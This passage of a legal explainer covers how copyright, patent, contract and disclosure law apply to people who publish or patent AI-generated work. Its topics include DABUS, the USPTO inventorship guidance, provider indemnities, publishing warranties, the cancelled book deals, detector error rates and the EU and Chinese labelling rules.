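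If a British magazine had printed the article, its publisher would also have a right in the page layout. This right doesn't depend on human creativity, and the publisher could use it against somebody who photocopied the page, but not against somebody who retyped the text.

### Copying in another country

The law of the country where the copying takes place generally applies. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a member country must protect authors from other member countries as it protects its own. The law of the country where the author seeks protection determines how far that protection extends, whether or not the author's home country protects the work. EU and Chinese choice-of-law rules also apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection.

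The consultant could therefore win in Beijing against a Chinese website that copied her article, even if she had no American copyright in most of it. Berne protects the works of authors without defining "author", so China could perhaps refuse protection to a foreigner's prompted text without breaching the treaty. But the judges in *Li v. Liu* based their decision on the user's contribution, which doesn't depend on nationality. She wouldn't need to register first in China or any other Berne country, because the treaty forbids members to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities.

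The same principle works against Li. If an American magazine printed the picture of the young woman, the Beijing ruling alone would not be enough for Li to win. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a federal appeals court in New York used Russian law to decide who owned articles from Russian newspapers, but American law to decide whether somebody had infringed them. A trial judge in the same city went further in *Bridgeman v. Corel* (1999) and used American law to decide whether photographs from a British picture library were original enough for copyright. The library lost because the photographs were exact reproductions of old paintings. On that approach, a US court would apply American law to decide whether Li was an author, and Li's prompts would probably not be enough.

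Copying on a website can involve many countries at once. If a company in Munich posts the consultant's article and people read it in Germany, France and the UK, she may have a separate claim under each country's law, and those laws may differ on what she owns. The company's home courts are normally the safest place to bring these claims. Under *Pinckney* (2013), a court in another EU country where people can open the page may also hear her case, but it can compensate her only for harm in that country. The UK Supreme Court decided in *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011) that English courts will hear claims about copying abroad if the defendant is in England. They would apply the foreign law to those claims.

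She can't avoid this by suing a German company in the US for copying that took place entirely in Germany, because the US Copyright Act generally doesn't apply to copying abroad. A lawsuit in China over one article might win her as little as the 500 yuan that Li received, which would barely pay for translating her forty prompts.

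## Patenting an invention that a model helped to find

Unlike copyright, a patent can protect some ideas. It covers a new and useful process, machine, product or substance that would not have been obvious to specialists. For about 20 years from the application, the owner can stop anyone else in the country from making, using or selling the invention, even someone who thought of it independently. Rewording the description of the invention does not give someone the right to build it.

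The professor's scheduling method would probably not qualify for a patent. US courts tend to treat ways of organising a business as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent, and the professor published the method too long ago to apply now. A drug is more likely to qualify. Suppose a chemist asks a language model for a compound that might treat a lung disease. The model outputs one that appears in no database, and she makes it and finds that it works on diseased cells. Copyright does not cover molecules, but she may be able to patent the compound if she applies in time.

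### Filing before publishing

An invention has to be new on the day the inventor applies for a patent. Under US law, the inventor's own publications from the year before that date don't count against the application. The European Patent Convention has no such general grace period, so an inventor's own article counts against a later application. Its two exceptions cover only disclosures made in the previous six months, either through an abuse such as a breach of confidence or through display at certain international exhibitions.

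If the chemist posts a paper about her compound on March 1, 2027, she can still apply for a patent in the United States until March 1, 2028, but she has normally lost the chance to patent it in Europe. Waiting is risky even in the United States. If a rival publishes a close variant in June 2027, the patent office may cite it against her application, because the one-year grace period excuses other people's later publications only if they disclose the same thing she did.

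Keeping the invention secret is also risky, because when two people invent the same thing independently, the patent generally goes to the first to apply, and users who ask models similar questions often get similar answers. The usual solution is a US provisional application, a cheaper filing that secures her filing date for twelve months. To protect her in Europe as well, the application must describe the compound properly, and she must file it before the paper appears.

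An inventor may already have told the chatbot about the invention. Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, think some recent rulings suggest that this might count as publishing it. Akopyan (2026), in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, accepts some of these warnings but argues that most misidentify what went wrong. A private chat differs from a journal article because other users can't read it. But European law can treat information as public once a single person who owes no duty of secrecy has access to it, so a provider's promise of confidentiality matters. Filing a patent application before describing the invention to a chatbot avoids the question.

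### Only a person can be an inventor

A US patent application must name the inventor, the person who conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Courts describe this as "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", so a research plan is not enough. Someone who only builds the invention and shows that it works, a step called reduction to practice, is not normally an inventor.

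Stephen Thaler, who also lost the copyright case over a machine-made picture, tested around the world whether an AI system could be named as an inventor. According to the Congressional Research Service, he claimed that a system called DABUS had conceived two inventions without human help, and named it as the inventor of both. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a person. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

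The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2023. Gowling WLG's *Patent Applications Must Identify Human Inventors* explains that a UK patent requires a human inventor, and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to apply for a patent. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) records that Lord Kitchin stressed the court was not deciding whether inventions made by autonomous machines should be patentable. He also said the result might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

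Thaler had more success with a version of that argument in Germany. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that an inventor must be human, but allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Similarly, a Swiss court refused in June 2025 to let Thaler name DABUS as the inventor, but let the application proceed with Thaler as the inventor. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected an application naming DABUS in January 2025.

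South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), but its patent office registers patents without examining whether they deserve protection. An Australian court accepted DABUS as an inventor the same year, but a higher court overruled that decision in 2022. Thaler has also appealed a refusal in Canada (GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent*, 2025).

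The chemist can't learn much from most of these cases, because Thaler insisted that no person had invented anything. She would name herself as the inventor, and a court would have to decide whether she was right.

### The US Patent Office changes its test

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given two different answers on when a person who used a model counts as an inventor. One is in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024), which used a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventors. Under that test, a person must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, the contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what specialists already know. The USPTO applied the test even to someone who had worked alone with a model.

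In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew its earlier approach of applying a joint-inventor test to one person working with a model. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI to laboratory equipment or a research database. The USPTO sees no reason to use the test in these cases, because a model can't be a joint inventor.

| Question | February 2024 | November 2025 |
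|---|---|---|
| What must one person working with AI show? | A significant contribution to every claim | That she conceived the invention, under the ordinary definition |
| How do several people working with AI decide who is an inventor? | The *Pannu* test | The *Pannu* test, for the people only |
| Can a prompt be enough? | Possibly, if she built it to draw out a particular solution | No specific answer |
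| Can a successful experiment on the output be enough? | In certain situations | No specific answer |

A claim, in this sense, is one of the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what its owner controls.

Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration rather than new law, since both documents interpret the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so examiners will probably ask the chemist few questions about her chatbot.

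Read literally, though, the newer test is harder for her to meet. In 2024 she needed a significant share in the conception, but now she must have had the whole invention in mind, clearly enough that a person of ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. The USPTO softens this by noting that inventors may use other people's "services, ideas, and aid", but it doesn't explain what happens when the idea a model supplies is the entire invention. Bloomberg Law's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* criticises the guidance for ignoring the differences between AI models. Neither version of the guidance binds the courts, so a judge could reject the comparison with laboratory equipment years after the office has granted the patent.

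### Who conceived the compound?

The chemist's claim to be the inventor is weakest if she asked the model only for "a compound to treat this disease" and then used standard methods to make the compound it suggested. Posing a problem does not make someone the inventor of its solution. If a colleague had suggested the molecule, the colleague would be the inventor, and the chemist's laboratory work would be reduction to practice. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the first researcher to confirm that a compound was active did not become its inventor, because someone else had already conceived its structure.

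Goldstein and Holman, two patent lawyers writing in the law review IDEA (2026), describe a 2025 project in which a generative model proposed nearly thirty million structures for possible antibiotics. The team made and tested 22 of them, and one, called DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had set the goal and the criteria, but did not know DN1's structure until the model produced it. Goldstein and Holman don't offer an opinion on who invented DN1, because they lack the full facts.

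Before the model answered, the chemist might also have identified the protein to attack, the site where a drug should bind and the features that would make the drug toxic. These scientific contributions would probably have satisfied the 2024 test. Under the ordinary definition of conception, they may still be only a research plan, because many molecules could meet her requirements and she didn't know which one would.

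Her position improves if the structure the model proposes is hard to make. Conceiving a chemical compound requires both an idea of its structure and a workable way to make it. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), a chemist who had developed a method of synthesis was a joint inventor of compounds made with it. If the model only draws the molecule and she has to devise an unusual way to make it, nobody has a complete conception until she does. Following a method from a textbook or from the model wouldn't help her in the same way.

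A researcher has a stronger claim to be an inventor if she changes the molecule that the model picked out. The USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, a hypothetical example issued with the 2024 guidance, concerns a professor named Marisa and her postdoctoral fellow, Naz. In the first of its two scenarios, a model scores about 20,000 known compounds by how strongly they should bind to a mutated protein in prostate cancer. Naz makes the top six and finds that the best one also binds to the normal protein, which would cause side effects. Marisa and Naz work out how to alter its structure and produce a new, more selective compound. The USPTO treats both of them as inventors of the new compound, but not the data scientist who trained the model for general use or the colleague who entered the data and sorted the scores.

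The result would probably be the same under the 2025 guidance, since Marisa and Naz decided what the new compound should look like. But this scenario avoids the harder problem because its model only ranked molecules that other people had already found. In the second scenario, the colleague who ran that model builds a new one for this kind of therapy and trains it to generate compounds with properties that Marisa has chosen. The new model generates compounds that nobody has made before. The USPTO used this scenario to illustrate the principle in the 2024 guidance that a person who designs, builds or trains a model to solve a specific problem could be an inventor of what it produces. That principle wouldn't help a chemist who typed her request into a ready-made chatbot.

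There is little doubt that a chemist is the inventor if she drew the molecule herself and only asked a model whether it might work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a company had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT before government scientists showed that AZT acted against the virus. The court held that the company's scientists had already conceived the invention even though they weren't sure it would work.

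### Can recognising and proving the result be enough?

The chemist can argue that no one had conceived the compound before she recognised what it was. Conception happens in a mind, and the law doesn't treat a model as having one. In *MacMillan* another person had already conceived the invention, whereas here the model had only printed a string of symbols. Courts have said that an accidental creation which nobody recognises is not a conception. On this argument, she conceived the invention when she understood that the string described a useful drug.

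Some decisions support her. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the patent office's appeal board held that a researcher who identified the active structure among several candidates was its inventor, because nobody had conceived it earlier. Chemistry also has a doctrine for unpredictable work, under which a successful experiment can be both conception and reduction to practice. The USPTO cited that doctrine in 2024 when it accepted that testing a model's output might sometimes make a person an inventor. It also cited *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which a scientist who found a protein sequence with an automated search tool and then experimented on tumours was a joint inventor of a cancer treatment.

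However, the USPTO warned in the same document that someone who merely recognises a model's output as an invention isn't necessarily an inventor, particularly when the output's usefulness would be apparent to any specialist. It relied on *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), in which the court held that someone who takes another's invention and appreciates its value has not conceived it. *Burroughs Wellcome* also weakens her claim, because if an idea can be complete before anyone tests it, her tests may only have confirmed it.

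But *Burroughs Wellcome* also helps her. As soon as she read the answer, she had a specific molecule and a specific use in mind, which is all the definition of conception literally requires. She lacks originality, however, because the idea came from somewhere else. Courts deny inventorship to people who take an idea from another person, but no US appeals court seems to have decided whether the same rule applies to taking one from a machine.

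Her argument looks strongest if the model gave her 500 untested structures and her experiments revealed an effect that neither she nor the model had predicted. It looks weakest if the model's output identified one compound, correctly predicted its effect and described how to make it. In that case she would do better to look for something of her own to claim, such as a modified molecule or an unexpected way of giving the drug to patients.

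### An error that nobody can correct

A patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct it. The Federal Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* in April 2026. Fortress owned two patents on a cable railing and sued a competitor. During the case it emerged that two employees of a Chinese company had helped to invent the railing. Fortress added one of them to the patents but couldn't find the other, Hua-Ping Huang. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) explains that an omitted inventor must receive notice and a chance to be heard before a court can correct a patent. Fortress lost both patents because it couldn't meet this requirement for Huang.

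The case did not involve AI, but lawyers quickly saw that it mattered for AI-assisted inventions. Huang might have been found, whereas a model can never be named as an inventor. Goldstein and Holman therefore describe the 2025 guidance as a trap. If a model contributed enough to leave the human's conception incomplete, the patent names the wrong inventors and nobody can correct the list. They want Congress to let the owners of inventions apply for patents without naming inventors.

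Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* draws the opposite lesson from the same case. It argues that because the law requires inventors to be named accurately and accepts only humans, the only coherent approach is to treat AI as a tool. This answers part of the objection, since leaving out a model doesn't omit an inventor. The Patent Act requires naming every *individual* who invented something, and a model isn't an individual. But the argument doesn't help a chemist who conceived nothing herself, because naming her as the inventor would be inaccurate.

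Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) advises companies accused of infringement to ask how the patent owner used AI, since the answer might show that no human conceived the invention. Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) expects similar attacks on antibody patents that rely heavily on AI. No court seems to have struck down a patent on this ground in 2026, and there is no well-known case of anyone trying. Suits over a drug often begin years after the patent application, when the drug is making money, so few inventions from today's models would have reached court yet.

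The chemist should keep her prompts, the model's answers and dated laboratory notes. Each claim needs a human inventor, so she should also be able to match every claim to something she worked out. If a claim covers only what the model supplied, she can drop or narrow it before the office grants the patent.

### Signing the inventor's declaration

Each inventor has to sign an oath or declaration that she believes she is an original inventor of something the application claims. A wilfully false statement is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The chemist is in little danger if she honestly believes that her work made her the inventor, since the law is unsettled and reasonable lawyers disagree. A manager who only bought the software, and signs as the inventor because the form requires a human name, does not have that excuse.

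The more likely penalty is losing the patent. Applicants must tell the USPTO anything they know that is material to whether the invention can be patented. If an applicant hides such a fact to deceive the office, and the office would have refused the claim had it known, a court can make the entire patent unenforceable. The USPTO's 2024 guidance listed evidence that a model made the contribution credited to a named inventor as an example of what applicants must disclose. The office has withdrawn that guidance, but the duty to disclose still applies because it comes from a separate regulation.

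Patent applicants don't have to hand over every AI chat. In *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (an IDS is the form for reporting earlier work), Akopyan (2026) writes that what matters is the information a chat gives them. If a chatbot tells a chemist that a 1998 paper describes her compound, she should look for the paper. If it is real, she has to disclose it, and she probably can't patent the compound itself.

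### Infringing a patent without knowing it

Someone else may already hold a patent on a method that a model suggests. Under US law, a person infringes a patent by making, using or selling the invention without permission, even if she didn't know the patent existed. A chemist who uses a patented method therefore can't defend herself by proving that the model produced it independently. A programmer who uses a patented compression technique suggested by a chatbot has the same problem, even if all the code is new.

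Describing a patented process in an article doesn't infringe the patent, because patents are public documents and a description doesn't use the process. The consultant could therefore write about one without a licence, but if she knew of the patent and encouraged her client to use the process anyway, she could be liable for inducing the client's infringement.

The chemist's laboratory work is riskier than the consultant's writing. The US exception to patent infringement for experiments is very narrow. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that a university could not rely on the exception for research that furthered its ordinary business, even if the university made no profit. A separate exemption covers work reasonably related to seeking approval for a drug, and it might protect some of her tests.

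Someone who infringes a patent unknowingly still owes at least a reasonable royalty. The owner can claim damages for infringement up to six years before the suit, but may get less if they sold products not marked as patented. A court can also order an infringer to stop, and can triple the damages if the infringer knew about the patent and carried on.

Before she uses a suggested method commercially, she should search a database such as Google Patents and read the claims of anything similar, not just the summaries. Chemical claims are easy to miss because one claim can cover thousands of related molecules without naming hers. The search won't find most applications filed in the past 18 months, because they are usually still secret. For anything valuable, she needs a patent lawyer and shouldn't rely on a chatbot's assurance that the method is free to use.

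Her own patent would let her stop other people from using the invention, but it wouldn't give her permission to use it herself. If a rival's patent covers the whole family of molecules that includes her compound, she could still need the rival's licence to sell it, even if nobody disputes that she invented it.

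## Contracts and disclosure rules for the person publishing

Copyright, defamation and patent law apply to the consultant whether or not she agrees to them. She took on further duties when she opened her chatbot account, and more when she signed with a magazine, a client or a book publisher. These contracts can make her pay for mistakes that the general law would excuse. Some of them, and a few statutes, also require her to disclose that a model wrote part of the text.

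### What the provider's terms leave to the user

OpenAI assigns users its rights, "if any", in their output. Anthropic uses almost the same words but makes the assignment subject to the user's compliance with its terms. This condition rarely matters in the United States, where unedited output usually has no copyright to assign. Paying for a business account doesn't guarantee unique output, because OpenAI warns business customers, as it does other users, that other people may receive similar text.

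*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined 21 documents setting out the terms that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek offered consumers in the European Union in November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service. All six services made the user liable for the output and accepted no liability themselves. None explained how users could control what the model writes, though all could close a user's account if the output broke their rules.

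Pandit and colleagues consider this unworkable, because the provider chooses the training data, the model and the hidden instructions it adds to each prompt, while the user can only reword her request. Their objection is weaker for text she chooses to publish than for text that only appears on her screen.

In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises European consumers reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaching the terms. But an addendum for commercial use restores the liability cap in the American terms. The addendum would probably apply to a writer in Dublin who sells her article.

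Programmers face similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents from the providers of nine coding tools and found that they consistently paired rights in the output with responsibility for using it. The providers differed more over indemnities. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require users to cover some of the company's losses, so a programmer who publishes infringing code might have to pay the toolmaker's legal fees as well as her own. One of the documents dates from 2023, so she should check the current terms of the tool she uses.

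OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from users that are businesses or organisations. If the consultant trades through a company, that company has probably promised to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims over its use of ChatGPT.

### May she present the text as her own?

Writing "I wrote every word of this myself" would clearly break OpenAI's rule against presenting output as human-generated, but a byline alone may not, since readers know that some signed books have ghostwriters.

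OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* goes further, requiring anyone who publishes a book written partly with the company's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, to disclose the AI's role in a foreword or somewhere similar, so that "no reader could possibly miss" it. The terms for ordinary ChatGPT users require them to follow this policy, but its rule on books mentions only the API, and its sample wording still refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020. A ChatGPT user could therefore argue that the foreword rule doesn't apply to her.

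The most likely penalty for breaching these terms is a closed account. Readers normally can't sue over a breach, because they aren't parties to the contract.

### Who gets an indemnity from the provider

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, indemnify customers of the API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare against claims that output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't cover beta features, ChatGPT Business or personal subscriptions such as the consultant's.

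If a client has ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's indemnity won't cover an essay that a writer generated for the client on her own account. Under OpenAI's business agreement, responses generated for other users don't count as the customer's output. The indemnity also wouldn't cover a defamation claim, because it is limited to intellectual property.

Even a covered customer can lose the indemnity in six ways.

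| OpenAI won't pay if | How a company's writer could cause this |
|---|---|
| The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe | She prints a paragraph after a plagiarism checker has traced it to an article |
| Someone disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features | She ignores a citation to the article she is copying |
| Someone modified the output, or combined it with products OpenAI didn't provide | She edits the paragraph |
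| The customer had no right to use the input | She pastes in a journalist's article and asks for a new version |
| The claim concerns a trademark used in trade | She sells a report under a rival's brand name |
| The infringing output comes from a third party's service | A connected app supplied the text |

The exclusion for modified output is the hardest on writers, because rewriting a model's draft is the surest way to own some of it under US copyright law but can also end the indemnity. OpenAI's version applies even if the change didn't cause the infringement. OpenAI could therefore refuse to pay if a writer had corrected one comma in a paragraph that the model had memorised, though a court might reject so literal a reading.

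A large customer could ask OpenAI to limit the exclusion to changes that cause the claim. A smaller customer can at least save the unedited output, which would show that the copied words came from the model. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also indemnify some of their business customers, under different conditions.

### The author's promises to a publisher

In a typical publishing contract, the author warrants that she is the sole author, that the work is original, and that it neither infringes copyright nor defames anyone. She also agrees to indemnify the publisher if any of this is false. She can usually break these promises without being at fault. If she honestly believed a chatbot's false claim about a public figure, she might have a defense to a libel suit, but she would still have broken her promise to the publisher that the book contained no libel.

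The wording of the indemnity can matter more than the merits of the claim. Suppose the executive sues the publisher, which spends $60,000 on lawyers and wins. If the consultant agreed to cover any claim that *alleges* a breach, she owes the $60,000, even if her advance was only $10,000. If she agreed to cover only breaches confirmed by a final court judgment, she owes nothing. She should ask for the narrower wording, a cap on the amount, and coverage under the publisher's insurance policy.

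The person publishing can't recover much of the cost from OpenAI. If she pays $20 a month for her subscription, OpenAI's liability is capped at a year's fees, or $240.

The word "original" is ambiguous. An essay written entirely by a model can be original in the sense that nobody has published it before. Publishers Weekly reports that Penguin Random House's contracts require "original" work, and that the company has also trained its editors to discuss AI use with authors because the word's meaning is so unclear. An author could argue that a model-written essay meets the requirement because it is unpublished, but the argument would be weak if the contract also calls her the sole author.

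A promise that she owns the copyright in the whole book is harder to defend. Under US law, she doesn't own the copyright in the generated passages, so she can't give her publisher exclusive rights in them.

### The Authors Guild's 5 percent

The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* include a 2026 clause on authors' use of AI. It requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text in the submitted manuscript and allows no more than "[a de minimis/5%]" of such text. The author and publisher choose between the two bracketed limits. A separate clause bars the publisher from using AI for substantive editing, which prevents it from adding generated text after the author has agreed to these terms.

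In an 80,000-word manuscript, 5% is 4,000 words. The clause doesn't specify how to count them. Suppose the author pasted in 3,000 words of model output unchanged, had a model draft another 2,000 words and replaced half of them, and had it polish 6,000 words of her own, of which it replaced a tenth.

| What counts as AI-generated | Words | Share of the manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text she pasted in unchanged | 3,000 | 3.75% |
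| Every word from the model that remains | 4,600 | 5.75% |
| Every passage that the model drafted or polished | 11,000 | 13.75% |

She has kept her promise under the first method and broken it under the other two. The second method is closest to the ordinary meaning of "AI-generated text", but she could use it only if she had saved every draft.

Editing can also change whether a book stays within a percentage limit. If her editor cuts the book to 55,000 words but leaves the 3,000 pasted words untouched, the pasted share rises to about 5.5%. The contract should therefore set the limit as a number of words in the submitted manuscript and state whether polished text counts toward it.

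The bracketed alternative, "de minimis", could be far stricter. If it means the same as in copyright registration, even fourteen generated lines in a children's book may be too many. Two authors who sign what looks like the same model clause could therefore have very different limits, with one allowed 4,000 generated words and the other barely a page.

The Authors Guild says the clause is meant to clarify that "original to the author" means the author, not AI, wrote the text. If the parties choose 5%, one clause would allow 4,000 generated words while another would require the author to have written the whole book. She should ask for an exception in the originality warranty for generated text she has disclosed.

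The consultant's 60,000-word book would need a bigger change to the clause, because its twelve generated project accounts total 12,000 words, four times the 3,000 that a 5% limit would allow.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette later bought the rights, released the book in Britain that autumn and scheduled an American edition for spring 2026.

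By then readers were already arguing about how the novel had been written. Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, traces the dispute to a mid-2025 Reddit post by someone who claimed to be a book editor. The poster cited adjectives before almost every noun, frequent similes, descriptions in lists of three and overused words. These habits are weak evidence of AI use because human writers have them too.

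In March 2026 *The New York Times* presented Hachette with what it considered evidence that AI had generated the novel *Shy Girl*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Hachette pulled the book a day later, cancelling the American edition and discontinuing the British one. Hachette said it had carried out a long review, but it never announced a conclusion about how the book was written. *The New York Times*, as quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, called the book apparently the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

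Ballard denies personally using AI to write the novel and says an acquaintance hired to work on the self-published version used AI tools without the author's knowledge. Ballard also spoke of taking legal action. Nobody has publicly established whether Ballard's account is true, and the cancellation doesn't settle it, because a publisher can drop a book over doubts alone.

Hachette's reasons are uncertain too. Wall suggests that doubts about US copyright may have played a large part. Rachel Noorda, a researcher quoted by Publishers Weekly, thinks Hachette was responding to the market. Noorda's explanation has some support, because Hachette also withdrew the book in the UK, where the law may protect text without a human author.

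Ballard's account describes something that could happen to any author who hires help. If a freelance editor secretly runs a manuscript through a chatbot, the author may unknowingly break her warranty. She would be liable to the publisher and would then have to try to recover her losses from the editor. She can protect herself somewhat by putting an AI clause in the editor's contract and comparing the edited file with her own draft before submitting it.

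### Deals lost over doubt

In the next large case, a book deal collapsed in late July 2026, before publication. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, had sold the crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* to Macmillan's Minotaur imprint after an auction among 14 publishers.

Reports differ on how much the deal was worth and who ended it. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* gives the best-known figure and says the publisher cancelled the deal, but that summary is AI-generated and misspells Falade's name. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) notes that estimates run from $2 million to $4 million, and reports that Falade's own agents withdrew the book, telling publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

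Falade admits using AI for research but denies using it to write the book. Falade also claims that nobody asked about AI before the withdrawal, but KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports the agent's claim that Falade gave conflicting answers. Falade suspected faulty detection software, which the agent denied.

Plagiarism Today considers it telling that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000. That suggests they had serious doubts, but it isn't evidence of how the book was written. The agents objected that they could no longer vouch for the book, but they didn't accuse Falade of generating it, so an author can lose a deal this way without breaking any promise.

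The Quebec publisher Boréal acted on similar uncertainty in October 2026, when it dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that an outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal could not establish how AI had been used. According to Glorieux's *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026), Orélien denied that AI had written the novel but had stopped trying to compile evidence. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its translation.

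A publisher suing to recover its advance over a false warranty would normally have to prove that the warranty was false. Before publication, it often doesn't need that proof, because many contracts let it reject a manuscript it considers unsatisfactory. An author with dated drafts can at least use them to answer the publisher's doubts before it decides.

### What a detector can prove

AI detectors look for statistical patterns more common in model output than in human writing. Their error rates vary widely. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays.

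Newer tools can do much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found error rates close to zero for one commercial detector, Pangram, on medium and long passages. That result may not hold for other detectors, models released since then, or text that a person and a model wrote together.

Even a good detector wrongly flags some human writing. Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of which are AI-written, with a tool that flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 manuscripts correctly and 9 wrongly, so about one accused author in eleven is innocent. If only 10 of the 1,000 were AI-written, it would flag 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly. In the case with 100 AI-written manuscripts, OpenAI's old detector would have flagged 26 of them and 81 human-written ones.

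Filters at Ingram, a large American distributor, wrongly identified a book as AI-generated, according to ArtsJournal, which quotes Publishers Weekly.

A percentage score is also easy to misread. Even an accurate score for *Shy Girl* couldn't show who used the AI or whether Ballard knew, and a high score would be consistent with Ballard's account that the acquaintance used it.

A detector also can't reliably enforce a 5% limit on generated text. In *91 Percent Human*, the writer thedreydossier ran some of their old work through a detector, which scored it 91% human and flagged individual lines as AI. If a publisher took the other 9% as the share of generated text, an author who had written every word would be in breach.

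An AI-detection score can at most give a publisher a reason to ask for drafts. A chatbot's reply left in the text is far better evidence. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In Their Novels* describes a romance, *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, that contained a note in the middle of a scene that the passage had been rewritten to match another author's style. The note is strong evidence that AI rewrote the passage, but it doesn't show how much of the rest AI wrote.

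### The EU's labelling rule and its exception

No general US law seems to require authors to tell readers that text was generated, although advertising a generated book as entirely human-written could be deceptive. The disclosure rule in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied to people publishing AI text since August 2, 2026.

The EU AI Act's disclosure rule covers text that someone generates or manipulates with AI and publishes to inform the public "on matters of public interest". The person using the AI must disclose this clearly by the time a reader first sees the text. Personal, non-professional use is exempt, and most novels fall outside the rule because they aren't meant to inform the public about such matters. The Act can apply to an American writer if people use the output in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever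 is higher. For a small company, it is whichever is lower.

No disclosure is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A magazine that properly edits the consultant's article and takes responsibility for it would meet both conditions.

Suppose she instead has a model write weekly posts about delays to public railways, and her website publishes them automatically. She would have to label them, because nobody reviews them. If she read and corrected each post first, she could probably rely on the exception, since the Act lets an individual hold editorial responsibility. It is less clear whether a quick skim counts as review. Under an early draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice, publishers would record who had approved a text and when, and she could easily keep such a log.

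Article 50 separately requires providers to mark output in a form that software can detect. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to give providers until December 2, 2026 to do this for systems already on the market. Text that she copies from a chatbot may therefore carry a hidden mark, even if she has no duty to label it.

### China's labels

China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, have no comparable exception for edited text. Providers must add a visible label to certain generated text, at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Anyone who posts generated content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.

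The platforms also check posts for AI use. If the metadata identifies a post as AI-generated, the platform labels it AI-generated. If the metadata does not but the user declares AI use, the platform marks the post as possibly generated. If there is neither identifying metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it marks the post as suspected. Because this last step can depend on detection software, a human author's work may be marked by mistake.

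The consultant would have to declare that her essay was AI-generated if she posted it on a Chinese platform, even if an editor had approved it. A user may ask a provider for output without the visible label, but must then add a label when publishing it. Nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label. The consultant wouldn't necessarily lose the copyright by making the declaration, since Chinese courts have protected openly AI-generated pictures whose makers could prove their creative choices.

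### Amazon's question for self-publishers

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, requires authors to say whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) confirms that this requirement was still in force in November 2026.

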